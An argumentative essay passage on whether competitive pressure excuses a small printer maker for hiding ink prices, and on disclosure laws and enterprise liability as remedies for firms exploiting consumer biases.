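Suppose the owner of a printer company with 30 employees would like to be honest about her ink price. Her printer would then cost $100 in a shop full of $70 printers. Unaware customers would choose a cheaper one at a glance, informed customers would do so after doing the sums, and she would have to close. If she hides her ink price to avoid that, she is less to blame than someone who does it to get richer. Her customers still have a complaint, though, because they have paid $150 whatever her motive.

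Few companies are in her position. In the draft memo that the FTC cited against Amazon, the fear was of a "shock" to the company's results, which is much less serious than closure. The first company to hide its ink price can't use competition as an excuse either, because its rivals were still honest. Even if another company would soon have thought of the trick, that wouldn't excuse the first one, just as a thief isn't entitled to an unlocked bicycle merely because someone else would have taken it by evening.

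Even real competitive pressure excuses only what it forces a company to do. The small company may have to sell a cheap printer and expensive ink, but it doesn't have to send its highest offers to people with dementia, or tell customers who call to ask about ink that it costs very little.

A rule that applies to every company can remove the competitive pressure to exploit biases. Suppose the law made every company print the cost of ink beside the price of the printer, and every customer read it. Nobody would pay $80 for ink, so no company could sell printers below cost. The printer would go back to $100 and the ink to $20. Companies would still make ordinary profits. Customers who hadn't known the cost of ink would save $30, and those who had known would pay $20 more because the others would no longer subsidise them. The renewal reminders in the proposed Digital Fairness Act could work in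 a similar way, because they would bind every rival at once.

In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (2000) suggested enterprise liability for dangerous products, a rule that may not require courts to decide which advertisements are manipulative. Under this rule, a manufacturer pays for the injuries its products cause even if it was not careless. A company that persuades customers to ignore a risk then gains much less, because it pays when they get hurt. The closest equivalent for subscriptions would be a refund for every unwanted renewal, though that would create the kind of moral hazard that Ferguson described.

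Rules take time to arrive, and a New Republic article on Akerlof and Shiller's argument credits individuals and social organisations, as well as regulators, with keeping markets tolerable. The owner of the small printer company could join them without losing any sales by supporting a law that makes all her rivals show their ink prices too. If she lobbied against the law, it would be hard to believe that she had hidden her own prices only because of competition.
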